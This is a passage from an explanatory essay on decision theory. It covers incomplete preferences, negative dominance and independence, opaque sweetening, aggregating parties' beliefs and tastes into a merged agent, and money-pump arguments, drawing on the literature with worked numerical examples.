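The Pareto principle can lead to the same pattern. Take two parties with complete preferences, one with w = 0.3 and the other with w = 0.7. Each values one of the prizes at 7 and the other at 3, so both strictly prefer the coin flip to (4.9, 4.9), and by Pareto a merged agent must too. If the merged agent ranks options only where the parties agree, it has a gap between (4.9, 4.9) and each prize. It then violates negative dominance, although neither party does. To satisfy negative dominance, it would have to prefer at least one of the prizes to (4.9, 4.9), even though the party that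 values that prize at 3 prefers (4.9, 4.9). A complete merged agent with w = 0.5 does this because it values both prizes at 5.

### Why independence leads to the coin flip

The argument for negative dominance is that a preference for a lottery needs an explanation. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines someone who neither likes nor dislikes gambling as such. If she prefers a gamble, it must be because of something she might win. Suppose she can't choose among three bundles. It would be odd if she had a clear preference between the first bundle and a coin flip between the other two.

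Lederman proves that independence leads to the same result even if the agent values lotteries at their average bundle only when a single good varies. One might reject the broader assumption that every lottery is worth its average bundle. It assigns the same value to a coin flip between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) as to one between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), although in the second case every gain comes with a loss.

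The proof concerns the consumer from Lederman's earlier example, who has no preference about giving up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. (In the two-goods example, an agent with w from 0.3 to 0.7 also has no preference about either trade.) We write outcomes as changes in her holdings, with apples first.

1. She is indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin flip between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), because only apples vary and the average change is zero. The same is true of a coin flip between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
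2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery that gives all four of these outcomes an equal chance.
3. Now improve two of the outcomes, by adding four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4). The lottery gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she strictly prefers it to (0, 0).
4. Two of these outcomes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), contain the same number of oranges, so a coin flip between them is worth (−2, 4). Likewise, a coin flip between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2). By independence, the whole lottery is exactly as good as a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).

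So she must strictly prefer the coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) to what she has, although she prefers neither prize on its own to what she has. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if she is risk-averse or values each additional apple less than the last, as long as every lottery over a single good is exactly as good as some sure amount of it.

An agent with a set of utility functions can satisfy both independence and negative dominance, for example if the set contains every function that never decreases in either good. But such an agent has almost no preferences about risk. It has no preference between accepting and refusing a coin flip that either wins it a hundred apples or loses it one.

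### Two ways to explain the preference

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that violating negative dominance can be sensible. In their example, a new employee can choose a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, or a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip gives her $150,000 and 30 days on average, which is less of both than the fixed package. If she cares about money and vacation and values both linearly, she has reason to prefer the fixed package to the coin flip, even if she can't rank it against either of the coin flip's outcomes. Negative dominance would rule out this preference because she doesn't prefer the fixed package to either outcome.

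This reply is most convincing to someone who already thinks that expected amounts of each good matter. Lederman asked why they should matter to a person who will never receive those amounts.

Another explanation is available if the utility set represents an observer's uncertainty about a definite w. The agent then prefers at least one of the prizes to (4.9, 4.9), but the observer doesn't know which. Lederman makes a similar point about views like John Broome's, on which it is indeterminate how two careers compare, so a lottery can be determinately better even though none of its outcomes is determinately better. Someone who thinks, like Ruth Chang, that the careers stand in a fourth relation can't use this explanation.

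### A theory without independence

Lederman also develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. On this theory, a lottery is as good as its average bundle only if the agent can rank all of the lottery's outcomes. The coin flip between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), so the agent prefers it to (0, 0). The coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same average, but the agent can't rank its outcomes, so the agent need not prefer it to (0, 0).

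The theory also includes *stochastic dominance*, which roughly requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Lederman proves that the theory's principles are consistent for an agent that has a preferential gap between two bundles whenever one contains more of one good and less of the other.

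Lederman has not found a formula like expected utility that represents such preferences, and there is no good explanation of why independence should fail where it does. Critics of independence, beginning with Maurice Allais in 1953, have usually defended risk-averse people, but the consumer in the proof is risk-neutral. A defender of negative dominance must reject either the second step of the proof or the use of independence in the fourth, though both look reasonable. Lederman remains undecided between negative dominance and independence.

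### A conflict with Pareto

In the example with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, the merged agent's gaps came from disagreement between the parties. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, which they revised in 2025 as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, derive a more general conflict. Their subject is which lotteries are better overall, given how good each possible life is for the person who lives it. They use five premises:

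- *Negative dominance*: a lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.
- *Personal Good*: suppose that, for every person and every possible life, one lottery gives the person at least as high a chance as another of a life at least that good. Then it is at least as good overall, and if any of these chances is strictly higher, it is better. The principle applies only if both lotteries give each person the same chance of existing.
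- *Incomparability Transmission*: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are unranked for that person, then the outcomes are unranked too.
- *Small Improvements*: if an outcome is unranked against two others, it is possible to make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person without changing this.
- *Richness*: the outcomes and lotteries used in the argument are among those being compared.

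Personal Good is a weak form of *ex ante* Pareto, which concerns people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves. It applies only when stochastic dominance determines which prospect is better for each person, so it makes no assumption about how much risk people should accept. Incomparability Transmission follows from McCarthy and colleagues' fourth condition, which requires a merged agent to find two options incomparable whenever one party does and all the others are indifferent between them.

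Suppose that the lives of an artist and a banker are unranked, and a small raise for the artist doesn't change this. A coin flip determines the lives of two people, Ann and Bob.

| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Artist | Banker | Artist with a raise | Banker |
| Bob | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Bob has the same prospects in both lotteries, an even chance of either career. Ann's prospects are better in lottery 2, because she gets a raise if she becomes an artist. So lottery 2 is better by Personal Good.

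Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. Incomparability Transmission implies that each outcome of lottery 2 is unranked against each outcome of lottery 1, because only one person's career differs. Small Improvements implies that a small enough raise for Ann doesn't change this. No outcome of lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of lottery 1, so negative dominance implies that lottery 2 isn't better. The premises therefore rule out unranked lives.

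The argument also works if we replace the banker's life with not existing, which is a problem for theories on which adding a person can make the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If we replace Ann and Bob with two groups, the argument applies even when every person's possible lives are completely ranked. The incompleteness might then come from a conflict between total welfare and equality, for example.

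Tarsney and colleagues also argue that if outcomes are completely ranked, lotteries should be too. They split two lotteries into equally likely states and replace each outcome with an equally good one, with different people in every state. They then move all the people in each lottery into a single state and leave the other states empty. Nobody's chances change, so by Personal Good neither lottery changes in value. The two lotteries now differ in only one state, so comparing them reduces to comparing two outcomes. The argument requires stochastic dominance, transitivity, and the assumption that different people can realize equally good outcomes.

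### Which premise should go?

Tarsney and colleagues present their result mainly as an argument for completeness, but they also discuss alternatives. Egalitarians have a reason to reject Personal Good, because it ignores how equal people's lives will turn out. Others might say that people benefit only from what happens to them, not from chances that come to nothing. Ralf Bader, who discovered the puzzle independently, would also give up Personal Good. But these objections would apply equally if all lives were completely ranked, so they don't explain why gaps in the ranking in particular cause trouble.

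Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural for defenders of incompleteness to replace negative dominance with a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, in every acceptable completion of the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes may differ between completions. In the example, if a completion ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two artists, one with a raise, are better than one of each. If it ranks the banker's life higher, two bankers are better. Apart from ties, the multi-utility model satisfies this principle, because a function that gives one lottery more expected utility must give one of its outcomes more utility than some outcome of the other.

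With infinitely many possible outcomes, Personal Good and negative dominance can conflict even if outcomes are completely ranked by total welfare. Consider a lottery with a 1/3 chance that only one person exists, with a welfare of −1, a 2/9 chance that this person has a welfare of 1 and two more people exist with −1 each, a 4/27 chance that all three have a welfare of 1 and four more people have −1, and so on. Total welfare is always −1, yet each person, if they exist, has a 2/3 chance of a good life. Reversing all the signs produces a lottery in which total welfare is always 1 but each person, if they exist, has only a 1/3 chance of a good life. Personal Good favours the first lottery, but negative dominance forbids preferring it. At least one of the principles therefore needs an exception whether or not preferences are complete, which makes the case against incompleteness less decisive.

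Lederman gives another reason for caution. The ranking of outcomes seems more basic than the ranking of gambles over them. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more. Valuing a casino gamble is much harder, but that difficulty is no evidence about how the bundles compare. Similarly, difficulty in ranking lotteries over careers may be weak evidence about how the careers themselves compare.

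### Opaque sweetening

Negative dominance compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other. A stronger rule, the *statewise rule*, compares outcomes only within the same state of the world, such as heads or tails. It permits an agent not to prefer a lottery if, in every state, the agent doesn't prefer its outcome to the alternative's.

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), Caspar Hare raised a problem for it that is now known as *opaque sweetening*. In a version from Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a coin flip has determined which of two vacations, A and B, is in a large box and which is in a regular one. You have a preference gap between the vacations, and $20 would not change that. Someone now adds $20 to the large box, and you must choose a box without looking inside.

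| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | A and $20 | B and $20 |
| Regular box | B | A |

The large box gives you the same chance of each vacation as the regular box, plus $20, so stochastic dominance requires you to prefer it. But you know you wouldn't prefer its contents if you could see inside both boxes, so the statewise rule permits you to take the regular one. Negative dominance allows you to prefer the large box because you prefer A with $20 to A alone, even though these outcomes occur in different states.

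Hare worked out a theory for each answer. Under *prospectism*, as *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* explains, you should choose the option with the best prospects, which is the large box. Hare cautiously favours this theory. Under *deferentialism*, described in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness*, you may defer to your better-informed self, who would have no preference. Miriam Schoenfield and *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* also defend the statewise rule. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends stochastic dominance, as do Francis and Gustafsson.

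Francis and Gustafsson point out that deferring to a better-informed self, though it sounds reasonable, doesn't work for every attitude. Suppose two boxes are identical except that one contains an extra $20 if a coin landed heads and the other contains an extra $20 if it landed tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know your informed self won't be. A defender of the statewise rule therefore has to explain why you may defer to a lack of preference in particular.

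Their positive argument uses transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, a principle related to independence that lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Suppose that you like apples and oranges, can't rank them, and prefer either to poison. If a coin flip decides whether you get an apple or poison, you don't care which side gives you the apple, and the same is true of an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles with three equally likely states.

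| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble only swaps poison with a fruit in the previous one, so you should be indifferent at every step. By transitivity, you are then indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in that the apple and the orange are swapped. So you also shouldn't care which side of a coin gives you an apple and which an orange.

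The same reasoning applies to the vacations. If you don't care which vacation the regular box holds on heads and which it holds on tails, you can swap them so that it holds A on heads and B on tails. The large box is then better by $20 in both states.

The table also illustrates the rival rule's trouble with transitivity. Adding a little money to both fruit outcomes of gamble 4 produces a gamble that is better than gamble 4 and so, by transitivity, better than gamble 1. But gamble 1 never has a worse outcome than the improved gamble, because you can't rank an apple against an orange plus a little money. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it obeys the *Never Worse Principle*, which forbids you to prefer an option to an alternative that never does worse. Intransitive preferences expose an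 agent to money pumps, which Doody considers more serious than those that incomplete preferences already allow.

Lederman adds that the statewise rule causes problems even for lotteries over a single good. Suppose one coin flip yields (−4, 0) on heads and (4, 0) on tails, and another yields (0, −2) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. If lotteries over one good are worth their average, the first is worth (0, 0) and the second (0, 1). But the consumer with apples and oranges plausibly doesn't prefer the second lottery's outcome in either state, so the statewise rule permits her not to prefer the second lottery.

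Like stochastic dominance, the multi-utility model favours the large box, because every utility function that values money ranks that box higher. Opaque sweetening is therefore a weaker objection to the model than negative dominance, a principle that even people who would take the large box may accept.

### What each way out means for a merger

The aggregation theorems still hold if we give up negative dominance, but the merged agent will then sometimes exchange a sure bundle for a coin flip between two bundles, neither of which it prefers to the sure one. This is a minor drawback for parties who want a merged agent to act on their preferences. In the example with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, both parties want the coin flip, so an agent that refused it would act against both parties' preferences.

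Weakening Pareto gives up more, because Harsanyi's conclusion no longer follows. If the merged agent has to respect unanimity only about sure outcomes, its utility function no longer has to be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Egalitarians may welcome this freedom. The agent could, for example, maximize the expected value of whichever party's utility is lower. It would then value both (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 and choose a guaranteed (3, 3) over a coin flip between them, even though both parties prefer the flip.

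The proof of the multi-utility representation needs independence to turn preferences into a cone, so it fails if independence is dropped. The theorem of McCarthy and colleagues also assumes independence. No comparable aggregation theorem is available for Lederman's alternative theory.

If the merged agent has gaps like those in the examples, it would have to give up both Pareto and independence to satisfy negative dominance. If it keeps independence and values lotteries over a single good in the ordinary way, it violates negative dominance whatever the parties want. If it keeps Pareto, it violates negative dominance whenever the parties all want the coin flip.

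Parties whose preferences have gaps can still form a complete merged agent, such as one with w = 0.5, that satisfies Pareto, independence and negative dominance together. A merger therefore doesn't require rejecting incompleteness altogether, which would bring back Harsanyi's original theorem. This agent violates Incomparability Transmission, because it ranks options that differ only in a way that one party can't rank. That would be hard to accept in a theory of what is good for people, but parties who want their merged agent to settle such questions might not mind. Under the Pareto* principle, this solution isn't available to parties who share the relevant gaps, and a merged agent that satisfies independence will then violate negative dominance just as they do.

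## What if the agents also disagree about probabilities, or are unsure of them?

So far, the agents have ranked lotteries with known probabilities. Many decisions depend instead on events without an agreed probability, such as a war or a warmer climate. Economists describe such decisions with *states* of the world and *acts*. Exactly one state is true, but nobody knows which. An act assigns an outcome to every state. A probability distribution p over the states describes a complete agent's beliefs, and a utility function u describes its tastes. The agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. When parties differ in both beliefs and tastes, Harsanyi's theorem turns into an impossibility theorem. A complete merged agent can then usually satisfy the Pareto principle only by copying one of the parties.

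### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes

Bewley proposed the inertia rule for a model in which an agent has one utility function but a set P of probability distributions. The agent weakly prefers one act to another if the first has at least as much expected utility under every distribution in P. Suppose someone who values money linearly thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 percent. They prefer a bet that pays $10 if it rains to a sure $2, prefer a sure $7 to the bet, and have a preference gap between the bet and a sure $5.

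In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) studies agents with gaps in both their probabilities and their utilities. Such an agent might have a set of probability distributions and a separate set of utility functions, and use every combination of the two. More generally, it might have a set of probability-utility pairs, in which some distributions go only with some utility functions. Pairs naturally describe a group whose members each have complete preferences, with one pair per member.

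Pairs are harder to handle than utility sets because the average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Suppose the two-goods example has two states, A and B. The first party has w = 0.3 and gives A a probability of 0.2, while the second has w = 0.7 and gives A a probability of 0.8. Each outcome contributes its utility times the probability of its state to an agent's evaluation of an act. In state A, (10, 0) contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first party and 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 for the second, averaging 3.1. In state B, it contributes 2.4 and 1.4, averaging 1.9. The average probability of each state is 0.5, so dividing by it gives (10, 0) a utility of 6.2 in state A and 3.8 in state B. The averaged agent therefore has w = 0.62 in state A and 0.38 in state B, although neither party's tastes depend on the state.

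Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's standard axioms for complete agents rule out tastes that vary with the state. They do this with a *state-independence* axiom, which requires a preference between two outcomes in one state to carry over to every other state. Nau drops completeness and shows that, without state independence, the remaining axioms let a closed convex set of functions represent the agent's preferences, and tastes in these functions may vary with the state. Adding state independence guarantees only that the set contains at least one probability/utility pair, because an agent with many gaps in its preferences has few to carry over. Nau therefore proposes a stronger version of the axiom, under which the set consists of such pairs and their averages.

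### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two parties can now choose between a sure (6, 6) and a bet that yields (10, 0) in state A and (0, 10) in state B.

| Party | Probability of A | Utility of (10, 0) | Utility of (0, 10) | Expected utility of the bet | Utility of (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Second | 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 6 |

Both prefer the bet, but only because each expects to get the good it values more. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. In either state, the bet gives one party a utility of 7 and the other 3, for a total of 10, while (6, 6) totals 12. A merged agent with w = 0.5 would choose (6, 6) whatever its beliefs, and so would violate the Pareto principle.

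Other complete merged agents do little better. Both parties think the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the merged agent must too, or it would reject some bets on A that both parties want. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, the bet is worth 2 + 6w, which is at least 6 only if w is at least two thirds. If it gives A a probability of 0.2, w must be at most one third for the bet to be worth at least 6. As we improve the sure bundle towards (6.2, 6.2), both parties still prefer the bet, but fewer merged agents do, and in the limit only exact copies of the two parties remain.

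A short proof by Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, shows that the problem is general. Harsanyi's argument still works if we treat each combination of a state s and an outcome x as an outcome of its own. The Pareto principle then requires

p₀(s)u₀(x) = θ₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + θₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) + c(s),

where the weights θ are zero or greater and c(s) does not depend on the outcome. Summing over all states gives the usual formula, u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ. Now take two outcomes x and y between which only party i has a strict preference, while all the others are indifferent. Subtracting the equation for y from the equation for x leaves

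p₀(s)(u₀(x) − u₀(y)) = θᵢpᵢ(s)(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)).

By the usual formula, u₀(x) − u₀(y) equals θᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)). So if θᵢ is positive, p₀(s) = pᵢ(s) for every state s. If there is such a pair for each party, all parties with positive weight must have the same beliefs. If no two parties have the same beliefs, only one can have positive weight.

Economists and statisticians have proved several versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied rules that derive the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They found that if such a rule respects unanimous beliefs and always leads to Pareto-optimal choices, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, Mongin (1995) showed that weak Pareto conditions imply a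 dictator when the members' probabilities or utilities are sufficiently independent of one another. A stronger condition requires the group to strictly prefer an option whenever one member does and no member prefers the alternative. Under that condition, even a dictator is impossible unless the members share either their probabilities or their utilities.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had proved a similar result for two agents in 1989. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they let the merged agent's tastes depend on the state, like those of the averaged agent above. They show that a compromise still exists only under very restrictive conditions if one can separate an agent's beliefs from its tastes. If one cannot, the averaged agent satisfies the Pareto principle, but its probability of 0.5 no longer has a clear meaning, because, as Nau points out, caring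 more about what happens in a state has exactly the same effect on choices as thinking that the state is more likely.

### Does an incomplete merged agent escape the impossibility?

Gaps in beliefs alone are not enough. If the merged agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, the proof applies to each distribution in the set. Danan and colleagues conclude that when the parties' preferences are complete, the merged agent's set must contain only one distribution, so its preferences are complete too.

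A merged agent with gaps in both its beliefs and its tastes can satisfy the Pareto principle and state independence. It can do this by preferring one act to another only when both parties do, in which case the two parties' probability-utility pairs represent its preferences. However, it cannot settle even one disagreement about outcomes without eventually siding with one party on everything.

To see why, suppose that the merged agent in the example decides to prefer (10, 0) to (3.5, 3.5). The first party prefers (3.5, 3.5), because it values (10, 0) at only 3. By the Pareto principle, each function in the merged agent's set must be a weighted average of the parties' two functions.

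1. An average with more than 87.5 percent of its weight on the first party values (10, 0) at less than 3.5, so the merged agent must drop it.
2. By state independence, the merged agent must also prefer (10, 0) to (3.5, 3.5) when the choice matters only in state B. At 87.5 percent, the average values (10, 0) at only 3.1 in that state. The highest weight that meets the requirement is 64 percent.
3. All the remaining averages value (10, 0) at 4.45 or more overall, so the merged agent now prefers it to (4.45, 4.45). Applying state independence again lowers the limit to about 30 percent.

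Each further round lowers the limit, which approaches zero, and the merged agent becomes a copy of the second party. Nau describes the same result in an example with different numbers, and finds that adding a preference against each of the two pairs leaves no coherent preferences.

So the merged agent can include both parties, but it must leave every disagreement between them unresolved. It also doesn't avoid spurious unanimity, since it chooses the bet over (6, 6) just as the parties do.

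### Parties with overlapping beliefs

A merged agent is easier to form if the parties are themselves unsure of the probabilities. In an example from *Robust Social Decisions*, the European Commission must evaluate a climate policy for France and Britain. France thinks the chance of 4°C of global warming under this policy is between 10 and 50 percent, while Britain thinks it is between 40 and 60 percent. Danan and colleagues prove that if the Commission satisfies the Pareto principle and gives both countries positive weight, it may use only probabilities that both find plausible, here 40 to 50 percent. By the same short proof as before, each of the merged agent's distributions must now belong to the set of every party with positive weight.

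A shared distribution also prevents spurious unanimity like that in the bet. If everyone prefers an act under all the distributions they find plausible, everyone prefers it under the shared one too, so their agreement doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs.

Under this theorem, the merged agent is at least as decided about probabilities as any party with positive weight. It may settle on a single probability, such as 45 percent. But if France's range were 10 to 30 percent, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to ignore one country. If a country were certain of a single probability, the Commission would have to adopt it or give that country no weight.

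### Leaving out spurious agreement

Another way out is to weaken the Pareto principle so that it no longer applies to spurious agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argued for this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, applying the principle only to choices that depend on events to which all parties assign the same probability. The merged agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs.

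Danan and colleagues restrict tastes instead of beliefs. Their *common-taste Pareto principle* applies only to acts whose possible outcomes, and all mixtures of them, the parties rank in the same way. In the two-goods example, bets whose prizes contain equal amounts of both goods meet this condition, but the bet on (10, 0) and (0, 10) does not. If there are two outcomes that all the parties rank strictly in the same order, the principle holds exactly when

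- the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with weights that are zero or greater and not all zero, and
- each of its probability distributions is a weighted average of distributions that the parties find plausible.

The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could weight all its members' tastes equally but rely mainly on an expert for its beliefs. France and Britain could use any probability from 10 to 60 percent, even if France's range ended at 30 percent.

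In the earlier example, the merged agent may have any w from 0.3 to 0.7 and any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8. It can have complete preferences, with w = 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 for A, and choose (6, 6) over the bet. Weakening the Pareto principle therefore removes the impossibility without requiring gaps in the merged agent's preferences.

Kurata and Nakamura show that, even with the restriction to common tastes, the same merged agents also respect any agreement that still holds when every party evaluates the acts with its own probabilities and with everyone else's. The bet fails this test, because the first party would value it at only 3.8 if it used the second party's probabilities.

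### Should one average beliefs?

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, use two separate principles for tastes and beliefs. They object to deriving both from a single principle because how much weight each person deserves is an ethical question, while what to believe is a question about evidence.

The first principle concerns events such as the tenth decimal of tomorrow's noon temperature being a 7. People who disagree about the weather will still give this event a probability of about one in ten, and the later the decimal, the more closely they agree. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to sequences of bets on such events, and only to preferences that persist as the probabilities converge. If the parties agree on at least one strict preference between lotteries, the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted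 sum of theirs, but its beliefs are unrestricted. The second principle applies only to acts with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. It requires the merged agent's beliefs to be averages of the parties' beliefs, or limits of such averages, which is the same rule that Danan and colleagues obtained. It doesn't restrict tastes, so one can accept or reject it without changing how the merged agent weighs them.

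Averaging can also lose information that people hold jointly. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of seven cups. One person learns that it is under cup 1, 2, 3 or 7, and another learns that it is under cup 4, 5, 6 or 7. Both now give cup 7 a probability of one quarter, and so does any average of their beliefs. Yet if they pooled their information, they would know that the ball is under cup 7. Pivato and Tchouante discuss a similar case under the name *complementary ignorance*, which is due to Mongin and Pivato. Because the two people agree on this probability for cup 7, even the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues would make the group bet against it.

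The result of averaging also depends on whether the parties average before or after they see new evidence. Suppose the parties who give A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 see evidence that is four times as likely in A as in B. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72. If they had averaged first, the same evidence would have raised their shared probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

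Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) avoids this discrepancy by using geometric averages, which multiply the probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, the merged probability is 0.8 whether the parties learn first or merge first. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only rules that combine tastes linearly and beliefs geometrically keep the group rational both at a given time and as it learns. A geometric average also gives cup 7 a probability of one.

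However, geometric averages can violate even the common-taste Pareto principle. Suppose one party gives three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the geometric average gives the third state a probability of 0.15. The merged agent would rather bet on that state than take a lottery with a 12 percent chance of the same prize, although both parties prefer the lottery.

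### Keeping the parties' doubts

The common-taste Pareto principle allows the merged agent to be more certain than the parties. The Pareto* principle limits this, but when probabilities are imprecise, it also applies to spurious agreement, as the example of the politicians Ann and Bob showed. This makes it restrictive. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if each party strictly prefers some outcome to another while all the other parties are indifferent between the two, Pareto* requires that either all parties with positive weight have the same single probability distribution or only one party has positive weight. This holds even if all parties have the same set of distributions. If the merged agent must also satisfy the ordinary Pareto principle, then in the second case it has exactly one party's beliefs and tastes.

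Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict Pareto* to common tastes as well. Suppose Ann and Bob now both gain 30 from the reform in the first state and lose 70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither weakly prefers the reform to the status quo. The common-taste Pareto principle would still allow a merged agent that assigns the first state a probability of 0.8 and so chooses the reform. Common-taste Pareto* forbids this because it requires that, for every combination of one plausible distribution from each party, the merged agent's set of plausible distributions contain some weighted average of the two. Here the set must include a probability from 0.3 to 0.6 for the first state.

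The merged agent must therefore keep every distribution that all the parties find plausible. In the original climate example, the Commission must keep the whole range from 40 to 50 percent, so its preferences can't be complete. The full Pareto principle excludes everything outside that range, so the two principles together determine the Commission's beliefs exactly. If France's range ended at 30 percent, the Commission could satisfy both common-taste principles with a single probability from 30 to 40 percent.

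A merged agent with a range of beliefs still has to choose between options it cannot rank. Suppose it has w = 0.6 and thinks the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. The bet on (10, 0) and (0, 10) is worth between 4.4 and 5.6, so the merged agent cannot rank it against a sure (5, 5). Danan and colleagues show that every completion that is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition values each act somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility. The more cautious the completion, the closer this value is to the lowest. A fully cautious agent values the bet at 4.4 and takes (5, 5), but it violates independence, as did the merged agent that evaluated options at every party's lowest possible utility. Using a single probability would preserve independence but ignore the parties' doubts about the probabilities.

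## How far can a merged agent with incomplete preferences be money-pumped?

An agent with preference gaps can lose out through a series of choices that its preferences allow, which philosophers call a *money pump*. It might trade away what it has and end up with a worse version of it, or turn down a trade that would have led to a better version. How much the agent can lose depends on how wide its gaps are, and even more on how it chooses when it has no preference.

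### Two pumps

Suppose a merged agent in the two-goods example finds any w from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable and holds (0, 10). At w = 0.4, every bundle from (0, 9) to (0, 11) is better than every bundle from (6, 3) to (6, 4.5). At w = 0.6, the ranking is reversed. So the agent has a gap between any bundle in the first group and any in the second.

The *single-souring* pump is the kind of series of trades that Bewley wanted the inertia rule to prevent. Someone offers the agent (6, 4) for its (0, 10), and then (0, 9) for the (6, 4). If it accepts both offers, it has given away a unit of the second good for nothing.

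In the *single-sweetening* pump, the first offer is the same, but the second is (0, 11). The agent has no preference for the first trade, so it may decline. It then keeps (0, 10) when it could have had (0, 11).

In both cases, the agent's preferences permit the loss without requiring it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. A pump is *non-forcing* if every step is rationally permissible but at least one is not required.

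Cyclic preferences lead to forcing pumps. In Gustafsson's example, a professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A, and the dean plans three offers. The first lets him pay $20 to keep A and end the negotiation. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if he refuses again, for C. The professor can decide by *backward induction*, which means predicting his later choices and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and A minus $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

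The single-souring pump gives an exploiter no such control. The agent may stop after the first trade, in which case the exploiter has only swapped one bundle for another. The philosopher Martin Peterson nevertheless thinks that a theory of rationality should not even permit a sure loss. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) describes his argument against Hare's prospectism, which permits any option that is best according to some completion of the agent's preferences. Prospectism therefore permits an agent that holds (0, 11) to trade it for (6, 4), trade that for (0, 10), and then pay a small fee to get (0, 11) back.

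Kaivanto's remedy is to choose the option that comes first in the most completions of the agent's preferences. Three strict rankings of (0, 11), (0, 10) and (6, 4) are consistent with the agent's preference for (0, 11) over (0, 10), and (0, 11) comes first in two of them. The agent therefore keeps (0, 11) and avoids the money pump. But the result depends on which options are included. If we add (6, 3), there are six consistent rankings, and (0, 11) and (6, 4) tie, each coming first in three.

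### How much can a short-sighted agent lose?

An agent that considers only the current trade, and accepts unless it strictly prefers what it has, can lose more than half its holding in two trades. If w ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent gives up ten units of the second good for slightly more than 6⅔ units of the first, because this is a small gain at w = 0.6. It then gives up those units for slightly more than 4.44 units of the second good, because this is a small gain at w = 0.4. The agent now has about 44 percent of its original ten units, and the exploiter has recovered the first good and kept the rest of the second.

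In general, let the agent's weights run from w_lo to w_hi. For each unit of the second good, it accepts any amount of the first above (1 − w_hi)/w_hi. For each unit of the first, it accepts any amount of the second above w_lo/(1 − w_lo). One round trip can therefore reduce its holding to almost the fraction

[(1 − w_hi)/w_hi] · [w_lo/(1 − w_lo)].

This is the ratio of the agent's lowest exchange rate to its highest. At weight w, one unit of the first good is worth w/(1 − w) units of the second. For the agent in the example, the rate runs from ⅔ to 1½, so the ratio is 4/9, or about 44 percent.

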